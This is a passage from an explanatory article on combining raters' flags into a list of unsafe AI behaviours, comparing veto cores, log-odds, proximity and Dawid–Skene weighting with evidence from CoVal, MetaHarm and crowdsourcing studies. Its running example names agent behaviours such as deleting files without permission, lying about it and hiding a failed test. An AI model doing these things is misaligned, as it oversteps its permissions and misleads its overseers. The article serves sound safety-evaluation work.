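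In Dong and colleagues' version, any option that a group blocks goes on the unsafe list. Let n be the number of raters. A group S of raters blocks option c if every member of S flags c and

share of all options that every member of S ranks above c > 1 − |S|/n

The disapproval veto core is the set of options that no group of raters can block. Suppose ten raters judge four responses from an AI model, and three of them flag response D and rank it last. All three prefer the other three responses to D. Those make up 0.75 of the responses, which is more than 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, so the three raters can block D. Two raters could not, because 0.75 is less than 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

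The members of a group need to agree on what would be better, and this creates a problem. If all ten raters flag every response but rank D first, nobody prefers anything to D, and the core accepts a response that everyone called unacceptable. Dong and colleagues therefore define an approval-weighted veto core. It compares the size of the group with the number of raters who accept c, instead of with the whole panel:

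|S| / (number of raters who accept c) > 1 − share of all options that every member of S ranks above c

Once more than half the raters flag c, the left side is greater than 1 when S contains all of them. The right side is never greater than 1, so they can always block c. An option that nobody accepts fails automatically. The table gives the number of raters out of ten who must flag a response to block it, assuming that they agree on which responses are better and that the others accept it:

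| Where they rank it among four | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| First | 6 | Impossible | 6 |

Under the plain core, s raters out of n can always block their worst s/n of the options. Under the weighted core, they can block their worst s/(n − s). Ten raters out of a hundred can block 10% under the plain core and 11% under the weighted one, so the weighting makes little difference to a small minority. For forty raters, the share rises from 40% to 67%. Moulin showed that s/n is the most a rule can allow without sometimes rejecting every option, so the weighted core may accept nothing.

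Doubling everyone's blocking power in the plain core would also ensure that a majority can always block, but then ten raters out of a hundred could block 20% of the options. With doubling, adding a rater who flags a response can also unblock it, because the group that was blocking it becomes a smaller share of the panel. The weighted core doesn't have this problem.

### Results on CoVal

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on several datasets, including *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which records a crowd's preferences between an AI model's responses to contested prompts. Dong and colleagues used a version in which annotators ranked four responses to each prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. They removed the prompts without any flags, which left 319.

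| Rule | Prompts where it accepted a response that a minority could block under the plain core | Prompts where it accepted a response that fewer than half accepted | Acceptance of the least popular response it let through (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 50 | 0 | 69% |
| Disapproval veto core | 0 | 52 | 71% |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The zeros follow from the definitions, so only the 50 and the 52 are empirical findings. On about one prompt in six, the majority threshold accepted a response that a united minority had flagged and ranked near the bottom. The plain veto core made the opposite mistake about as often. The weighted core avoided both mistakes and accepted roughly as many responses as the majority threshold.

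These rates would probably be lower on ordinary material, since the prompts were chosen because people disagree about them, and any without flags were removed. The test in the first column is also Dong and colleagues' own standard. Someone who thinks three raters out of ten should not have a veto wouldn't count those 50 cases as failures. Whether they are failures depends largely on whether the minority's flags are errors.

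### What raters have to supply

Both veto cores need a ranking or a score for every option as well as the flags. Suppose the team in the running example has only the flags, and assumes only that each rater prefers everything she left unflagged to everything she flagged. R5 prefers seven of the eight behaviours to copying a password into a log, and 7/8 is more than 1 − 1/5, so R5 can block that behaviour alone. But no group can block deleting files without permission, even though four raters flagged it. R1, R2 and R3 come closest, but the only behaviours all three left unflagged are items 6, 7 and 8, and 3/8 is just below the 2/5 they would need to exceed. The plain core would therefore put only the password on the unsafe list. The weighted core does much better, with {1,2,5,8}. If R1 had also ranked deleting files as the worst of the eight, R1 could have blocked it alone under either rule.

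This also makes the veto very strong on a small panel. With five raters and eight behaviours, any rater can put the behaviour she ranks last on the unsafe list by flagging it. If Do and colleagues' three annotators had ranked their 200 agent runs, each could have blocked the 66 runs she thought worst, so the veto cores make more sense for a crowd than for a panel of three.

Ranking four responses is easy, but few people could carefully rank 200 runs. A partial ranking may be enough if it includes the items the rater likes least. In some of the election surveys that Dong and colleagues used, many voters had ranked only their favourites. Dong and colleagues recommend also asking for the least-preferred candidates when minority protection is at stake. A safety form could ask each rater to pick the worst few items she flagged. Rankings and flags can also contradict each other. Some CoVal annotators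 ranked a response they had flagged above one they had not, and Dong and colleagues had to adjust the scores before applying their rules.

A team that has only flags should not invent the rankings. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives an example with three voters and four candidates, in which breaking ties arbitrarily and then applying Moulin's rule selects a candidate nobody approved, because each voter vetoes a different one of the other three. The paper instead proposes a veto principle that uses only approvals and gives voters who approve a larger share of the candidates a stronger claim to block one they reject. Under such a principle, R5, who accepted seven of the eight behaviours, would have a strong claim, and R4, who accepted only one, would have a weak claim.

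## The case for weighting raters by expertise

R5's vote on the password may deserve more weight because R5 knows more about passwords. A plain count ignores such differences, which can make the result less accurate. Suppose that R5 judges a behaviour correctly 95% of the time, that the other four raters each do so 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote of all five is then right 80.4% of the time, so the team would do better to rely on R5 alone. A majority vote among raters with 60% accuracy would need more than 60 of them to be as reliable as R5.

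A weighted vote can be more accurate than the best rater alone. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) consider a group in which two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. A weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because it follows the two best members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

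### Log-odds weights

The right weights come from the same likelihood argument that supports the ordinary consensus set, with one change: each rater i now has her own accuracy p_i, which is the same for safe and unsafe items. If her flagged set is at distance d_i from the true list L, its probability, with m items in all, is

p_i^(m−d_i) · (1−p_i)^(d_i)

Each disagreement between L and this rater therefore divides the probability by p_i/(1−p_i), the odds that she is right. Multiplying over all raters and taking logarithms gives

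ln P(all the flagged sets, if L is true) = constant − sum over raters of w_i · d_i, where w_i = ln(p_i/(1−p_i))

The most likely list is therefore the one with the smallest weighted total distance, in which each disagreement with rater i counts as w_i instead of 1. This is the weighted Hamming consensus set. The team can still decide each item separately, by listing it if the raters who flagged it have more total weight than the raters who didn't. If all the raters are equally accurate, and better than chance, the result is an ordinary majority vote.

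Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which deals with people who share a goal but differ in how well they can judge how to reach it, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley and Grofman give the same formula and point out that a person's weight depends only on her own accuracy, so a team can calculate it once and use it on any panel.

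A rater who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, one who is right 90% of the time has 2.20, and one who is right 99% of the time has 4.60. At 50% the weight is zero. Below 50% it is negative, so a flag from a rater who is usually wrong counts as evidence that the item is safe.

In the running example, R5's accuracy of 95% gives a weight of 2.94. The list then depends on how good the other four are:

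| Accuracy of R1 to R4 | Weight of each | Weight of all four | Most likely list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.62 | {8} |
| 70% | 0.85 | 3.39 | {1} |
| 85% | 1.73 | 6.94 | {1,2} |

If the other four raters are 60% accurate, R5 outvotes them combined, so the list is R5's own flagged set. At 70%, the four can outvote R5 when they are unanimous, which puts the deleted files on the list and keeps the password off it. Lying about the deletion is left off because the three raters who flagged it have a combined weight of 2.54, less than the 3.79 held by R3 and R5, who did not flag it. The ordinary consensus set {1,2} returns once the four are more than 81% accurate.

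If the assumptions hold, the weights also help at 70%, where the weighted vote is right on 95.4% of items, compared with 90.3% for a plain majority. But the result is odd because the team gave R5 more weight for R5's knowledge of security, and the only effect on the list is to remove a behaviour that has little to do with security.

### The specialist's silence

The list {8} is even harder to accept, since it omits deleting files without permission, which four of the five raters flagged. The calculation counts every item R5 left unflagged as a "safe" verdict that is 95% reliable. If safe and unsafe behaviours are equally common, this gives only a 21% probability that deleting files is unsafe. But R5's expertise is in security, and R5 may never have considered file deletion.

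The obvious fix is to give each rater a separate weight for each kind of item. Suppose R5 is 95% accurate on security and 60% accurate on everything else, like the other raters. All five raters then count equally on items 1 to 7, where the majority picks {1,2}. On item 8, R5's weight of 2.94 exceeds the others' combined 1.62, so the list becomes {1,2,8}, which is arguably what the team wanted. But someone still has to decide which items count as security. If the team counts "deletes files without permission" as security, that item drops off the list again because R5 didn't list it.

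AI raters seem to need separate weights too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues found that AI judges were unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but more reliable on overt harms such as violence. The language and style of the text also affected their consistency. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), AI judges agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall. None reached 60% agreement on self-harm, while the best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material.

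An overall score can hide such differences completely. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (Meir, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a population with two types of worker and two equally common labels. One type always recognises label A and guesses on B, and the other does the reverse. Every worker is right 75% of the time and agrees with other workers 62.5% of the time on average, so neither number distinguishes the two types.

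Their remedy is to estimate accuracy separately for each kind of label. Each estimate then rests on fewer answers, so they blend it with the worker's overall score. By default, the specific score gets a weight of m/(m+10) after m comparisons with other workers. If a safety team did the same for each kind of item, R5's record on security would make up half of the blended score after ten comparisons and 91% after a hundred.

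### Reference items

The most direct way to measure a rater's accuracy is to include reference items whose correct answers the team already knows, and count how many she gets right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) examines what happens when a team uses these scores in the log-odds formula.

The weight rises steeply as a rater's accuracy approaches 100%. Out of 20 reference items, 18 correct answers give a weight of 2.20 and 19 give 2.94, but all 20 give an infinite weight. Raters with imperfect scores can then never outvote one with a perfect score, and if two perfect scorers disagree, the weighted vote is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Berend and Kontorovich count that case as an error.

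Estimating a good rater's weight takes many reference items, even when the rater's score isn't perfect. For a rater with accuracy p on m items, the standard error of the log-odds weight is roughly 1/√(m·p·(1−p)). At 95% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.0 after 20 items, which is a third of the weight, and about 0.2 after 500.

Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight for small samples, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can never exceed 0.5, so the rule can't make full use of a single excellent rater. R5 would have a weight of 0.45 and four raters at 60% would have a combined weight of 0.40, so R5 would still narrowly outvote them.

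They also prove that a simple rule is optimal if the team starts with a probability distribution over the raters' accuracies. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the rule amounts to adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's score. A rater who scores 20 out of 20 then gets a weight of ln 21, or about 3.04, which seems a sensible default.

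The known answers usually come from experts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checked an AI judge, GPT-4o, against clinicians' ratings of chatbot conversations about suicide risk. Only the clinician rated the potential for harm as high in 61 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, and only the judge did in 53.

Experts may disagree on the answers, however. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight factors. Their ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others. Interviews suggested that they were applying different clinical frameworks. A rater's weight would therefore depend on which psychiatrist wrote the answer key. A team could limit its reference items to cases on which the experts agree, but those are probably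 easier, so the scores would overstate everyone's accuracy on the rest.

### Agreement with other raters

A team without reference items can try to estimate raters' accuracy from how close their flagged sets are to one another, and give more weight to raters who are closer to the rest. Brams and colleagues use weights of this kind in their minimax procedure. *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2019) provides a theory for this approach. Its main result, named the Anna Karenina principle after Tolstoy's remark about happy and unhappy families, is that good raters resemble one another while bad raters are bad in different ways.

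For yes-or-no items the theorem is easy to derive. Let f be a rater's error rate and μ the average error rate of the population she comes from. She disagrees with another rater when exactly one of them is wrong, so

expected share of items in dispute = f(1−μ) + (1−f)μ = μ + (1−2μ)f

If μ is below one half, a rater's average distance from the others rises linearly with her error rate, so the team can infer her accuracy from that distance. If μ is exactly one half, the distance gives no information about her accuracy. If μ is above one half, the most accurate raters are the farthest from the others.

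In the example, the average distances to the other raters are 3.25 for R1 and R2, 3.5 for R3, 4.75 for R5 and 5.25 for R4. Meir and colleagues estimate μ as half the average distance, which here is 2 items out of 8, or 25%. Solving the equation gives R5 an error rate of 69% and a weight of −0.79. The other weights are 0.79 each for R1 and R2, 0.51 for R3 and −1.47 for R4. The final list is still {1,2}, but R5's flag on the password now counts as evidence that copying passwords into logs is safe.

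These numbers are unreliable. Eight items are too few for the method, and the average pair of raters here disagrees about four of them, as often as they would if they answered at random. More items wouldn't necessarily help the specialist, though. R5 is far from the others partly because nobody else flagged the leak.

The derivation assumes that raters err independently, that each has the same error rate on every item, and that misses and false flags are equally likely. The general version of the theorem has an extra term that reduces a rater's expected distance when her errors tend to fall on the same items as other raters' errors. For example, if nine of ten items are easy and the tenth is a password leak that only the specialist recognises, the specialist makes no mistakes and the four other raters make one each. The specialist is then at distance 1 from every other rater, while the others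 have an average distance of only 0.25, so ranking raters by proximity puts the only perfect rater last.

Without these assumptions, Meir and colleagues prove only that a rater with more than nine times the average error rate will have a greater expected distance than any rater who is better than average. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so this guarantee can't apply to any rater when the average error rate is more than one in nine.

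The experiments measured how much the proximity weights closed the gap between a plain majority vote and a vote weighted by the raters' true accuracy. For simulated panels of 30 raters that fit the theory, they closed 64% of the gap, falling to 18% when four-fifths of the raters were unreliable. On real data, they closed 65% of the gap for sorting images into two categories, but only 2% to 14% for predicting events and 1.5% for a task with pictures of dots. A version that recalculates the distances several times, each time relying more on the raters who look best, did better on the images and the predictions but slightly worse than a plain majority on the dots. The weak results for predictions are perhaps unsurprising, since most people fail to predict the same unexpected events.

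### Competence or a shared blind spot

Greater expertise does sometimes go with greater agreement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled German TikTok content for hate speech. An expert's labels matched the crowd majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert's average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) with individual workers was 0.65, against 0.47 between workers. Proximity weights would have given this expert more weight than a typical worker. The crowd's mistakes seem to have been scattered, and the expert was looking for the same thing as the crowd.

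*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses. The AI judge o3 agreed more closely with the workers' average score (0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual workers agreed with the average of the others (0.320). When the researchers read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. This check was informal, but it suggests that o3's agreement with the crowd reflected competence.

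The medical evidence, however, suggests that proximity weights can give less weight to the expert. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether AI models avoid overconfident answers when a case lacks essential facts. AI judges gave the models credit for appropriate caution more often than clinicians did. The stricter clinician disagreed with about one in four of the AI judges' unanimous verdicts. On a panel of those judges and that clinician, the clinician would probably have been the outlier, and proximity weights would have favoured the more lenient judges.

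AI raters may also get high proximity weights merely because they are alike. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful posts about US elections, AI models agreed with each other more than human annotators did. The models could be more accurate, or they could have learned the same habits from similar training data, and the flagged sets alone aren't enough to tell which. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that a group of raters can boost its own weight by submitting similar labels. Two versions of the same AI model would do this without anyone intending it.

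Agreement is therefore better evidence of competence when raters work separately, have the relevant knowledge and make scattered mistakes. If they share training, instructions or a gap in their knowledge, they may agree only because they make the same mistakes. A few reference items can help a team check whether agreement tracks accuracy. Meir, Nguyen and colleagues fit a straight line from each worker's average similarity to her accuracy on audited items. The line has only two parameters, so a small audited sample can be enough to estimate it. If the line is flat or slopes downward, the team should drop the proximity weights. The reference items must include some specialist ones, because R5 would look no better than the others on a sample without any password leaks.

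### Experts, crowdworkers and an AI model on the same items

Jo and Wojcieszak (2025), in *MetaHarm*, had experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo label the same 19,422 videos as harmful or harmless. The videos were drawn from a pool of potentially harmful YouTube videos. The experts were ten communication and media students with extensive training in the study's categories of harm, and most videos had a single expert label. Three of 544 crowdworkers also judged each video, and GPT-4-Turbo judged each one three times from still images and text. The crowd and model labels were both majority votes.

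| | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos marked harmful | 77.8% | 65.2% | 54.0% |
| Videos marked harmless | 17.0% | 22.6% | 40.3% |
| Agreement within the group (Krippendorff's alpha) | Not given | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Match with expert labels (AUC) | – | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The remaining videos were unavailable or had no majority label. AUC measures how well a set of labels separates the videos that the experts called harmful from those they called harmless, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For yes-or-no labels, the crowd's score of 0.52 means that it flagged the harmful videos only about 4 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. For GPT-4-Turbo, the difference was about 40 points.

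The crowd's rate of harmful labels was closer to the experts' rate than the model's was, but the crowd was much worse than the model at picking out the videos the experts labelled harmful. Taking the majority vote of three workers did little to fix this. If the expert labels are right, giving one vote each to the expert, the crowd and the model would often let the crowd's near-random vote decide between the other two.

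Log-odds weights would largely prevent that, but proximity weights could create a new problem. The alpha of 0.78 measures how consistently GPT-4-Turbo repeated its own answers across three runs. If a team entered those runs as three raters, the runs would get high proximity weights whether or not the model understood the videos.

The comparison has clear limits for AI safety. It concerns videos rather than the behaviour of AI systems, the experts were trained students rather than experienced specialists, and current AI models are far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo. Jo and Wojcieszak also treated the expert labels as correct, even though experts who judged the same video agreed only 59% of the time about hate and harassment, compared with 87% for addictive content, such as gambling.

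## The case for correcting for how many items each rater flags

The crowdworkers in Jo and Wojcieszak's study flagged a larger share of the videos than GPT-4-Turbo did, but their flags were barely better than guesses. The number of items a rater flags is therefore hard to interpret without knowing why she flagged that many.

A rater who flags many behaviours may be applying a looser standard and flagging anything slightly doubtful, paying closer attention and finding problems the others missed, or guessing. In the running example, R4 flagged seven of the eight behaviours. If R4 has a looser standard, a flag from R4 is weak evidence that a behaviour is unsafe, but a behaviour R4 did not flag is probably safe. If R4 was more attentive, both kinds of answer are good evidence. If R4 was guessing, neither kind is evidence.

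Hamming distance treats all three cases alike. It counts each behaviour R4 flagged as one vote for listing that behaviour, and each one R4 left unflagged as one vote against. It also counts the seven behaviours R5 did not flag as seven votes for "safe".

### Dividing by the size of the sets

One remedy is to change the distance. Jaccard distance is the number of items on which two sets differ, divided by the number of items in either:

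J(A, B) = (|A ∪ B| − |A ∩ B|) / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two raters flag 20 items each and share 19 of them, while another two flag one item each and share none. The Hamming distance is 2 for both pairs, but the Jaccard distance is 0.10 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

In the example, the list with the smallest total Jaccard distance is {1,2,3,4,5}:

| List | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
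| {1,2} | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1 | 3.05 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1 | 2.82 |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 1 | 2.69 |

The same flags give two unsafe behaviours under Hamming distance and five under Jaccard distance. Part of the reason is that R5's Jaccard distance from any list without the password is 1, however long the list is, so it no longer matters that R5 didn't flag the other behaviours. But dropping R5's zeros earlier only left items 3, 4 and 5 tied under Hamming distance, whereas the best list under Jaccard distance includes all three.

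It does so because of R4, whose distance falls by 0.43 when {1,2} is replaced with the longer list. That is more than the total improvement of 0.36. Without R4, the best lists would be {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}. If the team adopted Jaccard distance to limit the influence of a rater who flags nearly everything, it has increased that influence instead.

With Jaccard distance, the team also can't decide each item separately. Adding the slur to {1,2} lowers the total distance by 0.14, but adding it to {1,2,3,4} lowers it by only 0.04, so the team has to compare whole lists. A rater who examined everything and found nothing unsafe is at distance 1 from every list except the empty one, so she has no influence on which non-empty list is chosen, although she may have done the most careful work.

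### Giving short flagged sets more weight

*Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* gives a statistical argument for trusting raters' lists more when they flag fewer items. If people listen to a speech and tick every language it could be in, someone who ticks only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than someone who also ticks Persian and Turkish.

The argument assumes that exactly one answer is correct. The Hamming distance between a ballot A and the set {a}, where a is a candidate answer, is |A| − 1 if the ballot includes a and |A| + 1 if it doesn't. The difference is always 2, so Hamming distance gives every ballot the same weight. The Jaccard distance is 1 − 1/|A| if the ballot includes a and 1 if it doesn't. That difference is 1/|A|, so an approval on a ballot with four answers has a quarter of the weight of an approval on a ballot with one.

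The experiments used 16 images of animals and 16 of textures, each with six possible answers, and 25 images of languages, each with eight. The 1/|A| weights were slightly more accurate than a plain count of approvals on all three sets, especially with few voters. A second rule, which estimates each voter's accuracy from how many answers she approved, did clearly better than the plain count on animals and languages but not on textures. Its estimate for each image relied on a single ballot per voter, which may explain the poor result on textures.

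In the experiments, an answer drawn at random from a ballot was also less often correct when the ballot was longer. This is weaker support than it seems, because only one answer can be right. A random draw from a five-answer ballot can't be correct more than 20% of the time, even if the voter always includes the right answer.

The second rule depends on a formula for the expected length of a ballot. A voter who judges each of m answers correctly with probability p will approve the right one with probability p and each of the m − 1 wrong ones with probability 1 − p:

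expected size = p + (m−1)(1−p) = (m−1) − (m−2)p

More accurate voters therefore select fewer items. With eight behaviours, the formula implies that R5, who flagged one, is always right and that R4, who flagged seven, is always wrong.

But a list of unsafe behaviours can have any number of members. If k of the m items are unsafe, the same reasoning gives an expected size of kp + (m−k)(1−p), and the conclusion changes with k:

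| Unsafe behaviours out of eight | Expected flags from a rater who is right 60% of the time | Expected flags from a rater who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

When half the behaviours are unsafe, the length of a rater's list doesn't indicate its accuracy, and when most are unsafe, the more accurate rater has the longer list. Most items could easily be unsafe in safety work, because teams often collect behaviours that already look suspicious. The experts in Jo and Wojcieszak's study, for instance, marked more than three-quarters of the videos as harmful. The argument for trusting short ballots holds when there is one right answer, but not when raters are identifying a set of unsafe items.

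A team could still use the 1/|A| weights as a rule of thumb. Each rater then has a total weight of 1 to divide among the items she flags:

| Item | Flags | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (deletes files) | 4 | 1.31 |
| 8 (copies a password) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 (lies about it) | 3 | 0.81 |
| 5 (repeats a slur) | 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 (hides a failed test) and 4 (drug dose) | 2 each | 0.48 each |
| 6 (refuses a request) and 7 (swears) | 1 each | 0.14 each |

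The password, which only R5 flagged, ranks second, ahead of a behaviour that three raters flagged. The team still needs a cut-off to turn this ranking into a list. A natural cut-off is half the sum of the five raters' 1/|A| weights, which is 1.15. Only item 1 exceeds it, so weighting by 1/|A| would produce a list of one item, while minimising Jaccard distance produces a list of five.

Raters also gain influence under these weights by leaving things out. If R1 cared most about the hidden failed test and flagged nothing else, that item's score would rise from 0.48 to 1.14, moving it from joint fifth place to first. A conscientious safety reviewer who flags every doubtful case would lose influence to a careless one who stops after the first problem. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* acknowledges that its methods may fail if voters don't answer truthfully. They may also fail if a large group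 of non-experts is overconfident while the experts are unsure.

### A hit rate and a false-flag rate

A better correction describes each rater by her hit rate p, the probability that she flags an unsafe item, and her false-flag rate q, the probability that she flags a safe one. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls this the two-coin model, because each rater decides as if by tossing one coin for unsafe items and another for safe ones.

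A flag is p/q times as likely if the item is unsafe as it is if the item is safe. Leaving the item unflagged is (1−p)/(1−q) times as likely. If raters make their mistakes independently, the team can multiply these ratios, or add their logarithms:

- each rater who flagged the item adds ln(p/q);
- each rater who left it unflagged adds ln((1−p)/(1−q)), which is negative for any rater whose hit rate exceeds her false-flag rate.

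If safe and unsafe items are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the item goes on the list when the sum is above zero. If q = 1 − p, a flag and the absence of one have equal weights with opposite signs, and the rule becomes the log-odds weighting from the previous section.

If a team uses both a hit rate and a false-flag rate for each rater, it can give a rater's flags much more weight than her silence. Suppose R5 catches only 30% of unsafe behaviours, because most have nothing to do with security, but flags just 0.5% of safe ones. The other four raters each have a hit rate of 70% and a false-flag rate of 30%. A flag from one of them adds 0.85 to the log-odds that a behaviour is unsafe, and a silence subtracts 0.85. A flag from R5 adds ln(0.3/0.005) = 4.09, while her silence subtracts only 0.35.

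| Item | Sum | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.34 | 79% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | −0.35 each | 41% each |
| 6 and 7 | −2.05 each | 11% each |

The list is {1,2,8}, which the team would also have got by weighting R5 separately on security, but this method doesn't require anyone to decide which items belong to security. Weighting each rater by a single accuracy figure could not have produced this list. If half the behaviours are unsafe, R5 is right about 65% of the time and the others 70%, so R5 would have had the lowest weight on the panel.

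The two rates also separate the possible reasons for R4's long flagged set. Suppose R1, R2, R3 and R5 keep the rates above, and only the description of R4 changes:

| R4's behaviour | Hit rate | False-flag rate | A flag adds | Silence adds | Resulting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser standard | 95% | 80% | 0.17 | −1.39 | {1,2,8} |
| Closer attention | 95% | 10% | 2.25 | −2.89 | {1,2,3,4,5} |
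| Guessing | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 | 0 | {1,2,8} |

Assuming that R4 is the most careful rater adds to the consensus set three behaviours that only one other rater flagged, and removes the password. Switching to Jaccard distance produces the same set, so in this example it has the same effect as making that assumption.

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a spammer as a rater whose hit rate, p, equals her false-flag rate, q, because her labels are then unrelated to the truth. Each rater's score is (p − q)², which is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect rater. A rater with a strong tendency to flag can still score well. So can a rater whose hit rate is below her false-flag rate, because the team can reverse her answers.

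The score is a sensible way to find people who click at random, but a team should be wary of dropping everyone near the bottom. R5 scores 0.09 and the other raters in the first calculation score 0.16, so R5 would be dropped first. The score measures how informative a rater is overall, and R5 is very informative about a few items but uninformative about most.

### Estimating the rates from the flags alone

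If the team has reference items with known answers, it can count hits and false flags directly. Otherwise it can use a method that Dawid and Skene (1979) published in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to measure the errors in patients' medical records when nobody knew the patient's true condition. For flags, the method goes as follows:

1. Give every item a provisional probability of being unsafe, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
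2. Estimate each rater's hit rate by adding up the probabilities of the items she flagged and dividing by the total for all items. Do the same with the probabilities of being safe to get her false-flag rate.
3. Use these rates, and the estimated share of unsafe items, to recalculate every item's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Each round either raises the probability of the observed flags under the model or leaves it the same.

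The first round on the example shows a difficulty, because R5's flag comes to count as evidence that copying a password into a log is safe. The eight behaviours start with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 3.2. R5's hit rate is then 0.2/3.2, or 6%, which is lower than R5's false-flag rate of 0.8/4.8, or 17%.

Allouche and colleagues use a simpler version, which makes a yes-or-no decision about each item instead of calculating a probability. It then re-estimates the raters from those decisions, decides again, and continues until nothing changes. The team can also specify the smallest and largest number of correct answers. In their worked example, three raters answer four questions with the same five options, of which one or two are correct each time:

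| Rater | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 3 |

The algorithm starts by giving C three times as much weight as A, because C's answers are closest on average to the others'. It first chooses {2,4}, {2,5}, {2,3} and {1,3}. A picked three of these eight options and two of the twelve rejected ones, so A has a hit rate of 38% and a false-flag rate of 17%. C picked seven of the eight and two of the twelve, for rates of 88% and 17%. The algorithm also updates how common each option is, then decides again. After five rounds it settles on {2,3}, {2,3}, {2,3} and {3}.

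C picked all seven of these answers. On question 4, the algorithm followed C even though A and B agreed on option 1. C also picked far more options than the others, nine compared with five and four. Correcting for how much people flag can therefore increase the influence of the person who flags most. That would be right if C is the attentive rater, but the example has no answer key to check this against.

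### The football quiz and other tests

Allouche and colleagues tested the algorithm with a football quiz, which had known answers. They showed 76 participants 15 pictures from matches between five famous clubs and asked which teams they could see. Each picture contained players from one or two teams. Participants earned a point when their answer included every correct team, and ties went to whoever had picked fewer teams overall. Only two participants picked all five teams for every picture.

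| Method | Correct decisions about single teams | Pictures with every team right |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating algorithm, told that one or two teams appear | 88% | 60% |
| Alternating algorithm, any number allowed | 86% | 53% |
| Most common answer | 84% | 46% |
| Majority vote | 80% | 26% |

The 15 pictures required 75 decisions about single teams. The best method got six more of these right than the majority vote did, which raised the number of completely correct pictures from four to nine. The requirement to return one or two teams for each picture gave both methods some help. An AI safety team rarely knows how many unsafe behaviours to expect, so the algorithm's result without that information, 53%, is more relevant.

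Starting with proximity weights also worked better than starting with equal or random ones. These weights suit a football quiz, where fans tend to agree on the right answer, but they would suit R5 less well.

There is broader support from ordinary labelling tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, compared majority voting with the Dawid–Skene method on five datasets, and the latter made fewer errors on all of them:

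| Task | Items | Raters | Majority vote errors | Dawid–Skene errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Quality of documents | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 52 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Relevance of search results | 2,665 | 177 | 26.9% | 15.7% |

These panels were much larger than those in safety projects, which usually have three or five raters. All 39 raters labelled every bird, which probably explains why the method did so well with only 108 items.

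*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) explains that the gain should be greatest when most raters guess, because their guesses outweigh the votes of the few who know the answer. For example, with five perfect raters and 100 who toss a coin, a majority vote is right only about 69% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method can detect that the five keep agreeing with one another and give them nearly all the weight.

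### How many items are enough

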